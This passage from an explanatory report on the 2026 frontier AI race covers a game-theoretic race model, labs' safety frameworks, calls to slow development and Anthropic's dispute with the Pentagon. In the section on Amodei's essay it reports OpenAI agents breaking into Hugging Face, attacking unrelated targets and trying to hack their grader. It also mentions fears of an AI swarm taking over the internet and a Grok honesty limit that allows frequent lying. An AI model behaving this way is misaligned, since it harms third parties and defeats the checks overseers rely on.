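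Open-weight models as a group show the same pattern. In April 2026 the best of them, all Chinese, were within three to six points of the closed leaders, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By November the gap was about 19 points. Part of the increase comes from the harder tests, which spread the models' scores out, but a nearly closed gap can also reopen quickly.

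Distillation helps newcomers in the same limited way. Inkling's borrowed data gave Thinking Machines a faster start but left it well behind the leaders.

A new method could take a newcomer past the leaders, and SSI and AMI Labs are counting on one. OpenAI overtook Google in 2020 by betting on scale before its richer rival did. But methods are hard to keep secret. OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it worked, and four months later DeepSeek published its own recipe for reasoning models. If SSI has solved continual learning, the leaders may need only months to reproduce its method, and they could then apply it with far more chips. This makes SSI's secrecy easier to understand, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether SSI has found anything valuable.

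The next models will be a fairer test, because the newcomers should have far more compute. SSI expects its tenfold increase, Reflection has its contracts with SpaceX and Nebius, and Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia in March to deploy a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. That is at least 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round, so others will have to finance most of it. When Huang briefly left Nvidia in November 2026, one investor worried that the company's investments in AI start-ups could fall to zero, according to the newsletter Newcomer. He soon returned, but all three American newcomers still rely on Nvidia for money and chips.

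## Promising safety while competing

A lab that delays a model for more testing bears the cost alone, because its rivals keep selling theirs. But a serious accident with a powerful model could hurt all the labs and everyone else, so each lab would be better off if they all took care. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have responded with written promises about when they will hold back. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

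### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this dilemma mathematically nine years before ChatGPT was released. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

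A team that wins with a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices, and it depends on what the teams know about one another. The percentages below are for e = 1 and μ = 2. The value of s cannot exceed 1.

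| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Disaster, 2 teams | Disaster, 3 teams | Disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | μ / (n × e) | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | c / (1 + (n − 1) × e) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | Lead over the second team / e | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In a model with two teams that know only their own capability, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. Capability is a random number between 0 and 2, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and a disaster follows one time in three.

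Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak must gamble to have any chance, and a strong team that expects this cuts its own precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and more teams usually means a narrower lead. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams and greater enmity add most to the danger when taking risks matters more than skill in winning. If the teams care little about who wins, an additional team can reduce the danger, because the best team in a larger group is likely to be more skilled.

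The American contest resembles the race model's case in which everything is public, since Artificial Analysis scores the leading AI models within days of release and the gaps are small. The race model fits badly in other ways. It has one finish line and one prize, but the lead has changed hands more than a dozen times since 2023, and the firms behind the leader still earn billions. In the race model, safety is also purely a competitive disadvantage. Mark Zuckerberg argues that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a lab that neglects this will fall behind, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. His argument holds for faults that customers notice, but it is much weaker for rare catastrophes or for models that only the lab's own staff use.

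The teams in the model also cannot inspect one another's precautions or sign a binding agreement. Real firms could do both with a government's help, and most proposals for slowing the race depend on this.

### The written frameworks

The firms mostly promise that if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, they will have stated safeguards in place or hold the model back. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these promises to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves with use. He admitted that they were often vague and thinly justified, and suggested that critics watch how often firms revise them and whether the firms settle the open questions. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, later joined the company and worked on its safety framework.

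| Firm and framework | What triggers action | Who decides | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | February 2026: gave up its promise to stop training if safeguards were not ready |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or self-improvement | The chief executive or someone he names; a committee of the Foundation can overrule | April 2025: removed persuasion; may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them |
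| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Internal review bodies | September 2025: added manipulation, and reviews of some models used only inside Google |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Whether the model would make a listed catastrophe possible | Senior managers | April 2026: a new version also covers loss of control |
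| xAI, Risk Management Framework (draft February 2025) | Scores on set tests | Staff responsible for each risk | August 2025: final version, three months after its own deadline |

All five firms decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Only OpenAI has a committee outside management with formal power to stop a release.

Anthropic made the most important change. In 2023 it promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, but it will delay development only if it believes it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, which makes the promise to delay weakest when the race is closest. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine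 that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The same reasoning underlies the race model and OpenAI's clause about rivals.

Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic first applied its tighter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar steps with ChatGPT's agent two months later. Google added reviews of internal models, which matter more as labs use their models to do research. xAI set numerical limits, though some were easy to meet, such as an honesty limit that allowed Grok to lie in just under half of test cases.

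Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues this proves that a company can submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real". The separation may help, because a firm that could be fined for breaking an ambitious promise has a reason to make a modest one.

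The best-known independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Outside experts then graded each firm in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Firm | Overall grade, December 2025 |
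|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

No firm got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The method rewards firms that publish a lot, so it may undervalue good practices that firms keep private. The institute has campaigned for a pause, although the outside experts set the grades. The grades predate Anthropic's retreat of February 2026 and Meta's Muse models, and the institute has since issued a Summer 2026 edition.

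### Promises under pressure

Compute is a useful measure of a lab's priorities because every team wants more of it. In a sample week of July 2026, Anthropic gave 6 per cent of its research compute to safety. If that share had held for the first half of the year, when Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and staff use of Claude, safety work would have received

0.06 × 5.93 = $0.36 billion

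That is about 35 times the yearly budget of the government's testing centre, but only a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on making models more capable. One week may not be typical, and the division between safety and capability spending is partly arbitrary, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

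Some safety reports have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety report, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. Each model took first place in a ranking, so the firms delayed or skipped these reports when they had the most to gain.

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew wide attention. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month's Center for AI Safety newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought current models posed little danger. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". According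 to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary.

Two departures from companies with thousands of staff are too few to show how common such views are. Robinson's departure carries more weight than most because he had worked on the documents outsiders use to judge OpenAI. Hubinger's estimate is also notable because he has stayed even though he thinks the danger is large.

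### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) in mid-September, soon after Coxon's resignation. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

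He made three requests:

1. Every frontier developer should give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments should try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

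Anthropic immediately committed to the first request. In the race model, rivals cannot make a binding agreement until they can see one another's precautions, which evaluators would let them do.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The two governments that mattered most rejected the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered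 "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

Zuckerberg refused to join. He argued that each lab had the duty, the incentive and the means to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for months without asking anyone else to do the same (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He wanted labs to spend most of their compute on serving people instead of on recursive self-improvement. Meta's position hardened on 22 November, when its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that people could hardly keep control of fully unconstrained self-improvement (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Some accounts describe Meta as supporting an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement,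 which goes beyond the words TheWrap quotes. Such a ban would hurt Meta less than Anthropic, whose business plan relies on Claude improving its successors, but the warning may still be sincere.

Releases sped up that autumn, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was among them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed about six weeks after the essay, that it needs steady releases to compete. That need is consistent with asking for a rule that binds everyone, but it is also a reason to doubt that the company would slow down for long by itself.

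Critics suspected a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that regulation suited to labs that can afford many lawyers would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee the officials with the power to stop a model (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

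Slower progress at the frontier would help the incumbents by keeping each model competitive for longer, which would matter to a company with $900 billion of computing commitments. But limits on the most capable models would restrict the leaders most and give firms like Reflection time to catch up. The cost of audits and paperwork is a bigger threat to newcomers, though a law could reduce it by exempting them until they approach the frontier.

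The first results came quickly but were weak. Trump's voluntary accord of 29 September asks each firm for outside audits, an internal team to check its controls, and an independent board committee to oversee them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Evaluators started work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that the labs have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

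On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and rules to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), regulators could extend the wait, and could block the training or release of models above certain thresholds if safeguards were missing, even without proof of immediate danger.

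Anthropic also announced that it had put off pre-training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It barred any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company delayed the internal use of one frontier model and plans to move 100 more employees to safety teams.

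On the four-month doubling of task length that Anthropic reports, a six-week delay leaves a lab's next model behind by a factor of

2^(1.4 / 4) = 1.3

so the sacrifice is real but modest. Anthropic also made it from first place, three points ahead of OpenAI on the Intelligence Index. The race model predicts that a leader will spend its lead on safety in this way, and a harder test will come if a rival overtakes Anthropic before January. Investors seem not to have minded, since the shares stood well above their offer price four days later.

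Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's answer the same day, and it put more weight on competition. They see competition as a check on concentrated power, but want common standards so that careful labs do not fall behind. They propose limits, adjustable over time, on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would require a lab to prove its safeguards are adequate before it crosses the next threshold.

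Others wanted much stronger measures. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, had already called in September for immediate limits on AI self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that people cannot control. Amodei still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the world would lose its benefits.

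### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to break a different kind of promise, which limited how its AI could be used. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Claude came into use on classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought AI was not yet reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considers a violation of basic rights.

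In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and allow every lawful use. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their military work. The armed forces still needed it and used it in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

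Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training in the same week that it kept another promise by defying Hegseth. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, although the designation cost far more. A halt in training could have lost the company its place at the frontier.

Anthropic's rivals accepted more flexible terms. xAI agreed to all lawful uses shortly before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order, and Altman later admitted that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These look at least as strict as Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful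 purposes and tied the weapons limit to existing law and Pentagon policy. That limit could change if the government changed its policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use.

In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and in April 2026 it reportedly agreed to allow its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

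Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that a constrained model would shut down during an operation.

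Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains how the courts reached opposite results. The law before the Washington court covers the risk that a supplier may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" its software. The majority held that the law does not require bad intentions, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also accepted that the government had acted because negotiations failed, whereas Lin had found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements.

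The law firm warns that this reasoning could apply to almost any contractor that sets conditions. It certainly applies to OpenAI and Google, which also train and update their models. A lab that writes limits into a military contract now risks being put on the same list if it enforces them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic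 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He claimed that its terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which would go well beyond the two limits Anthropic describes. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed. Its revenue still rose about 13-fold over the year, so it could afford to keep its promise.
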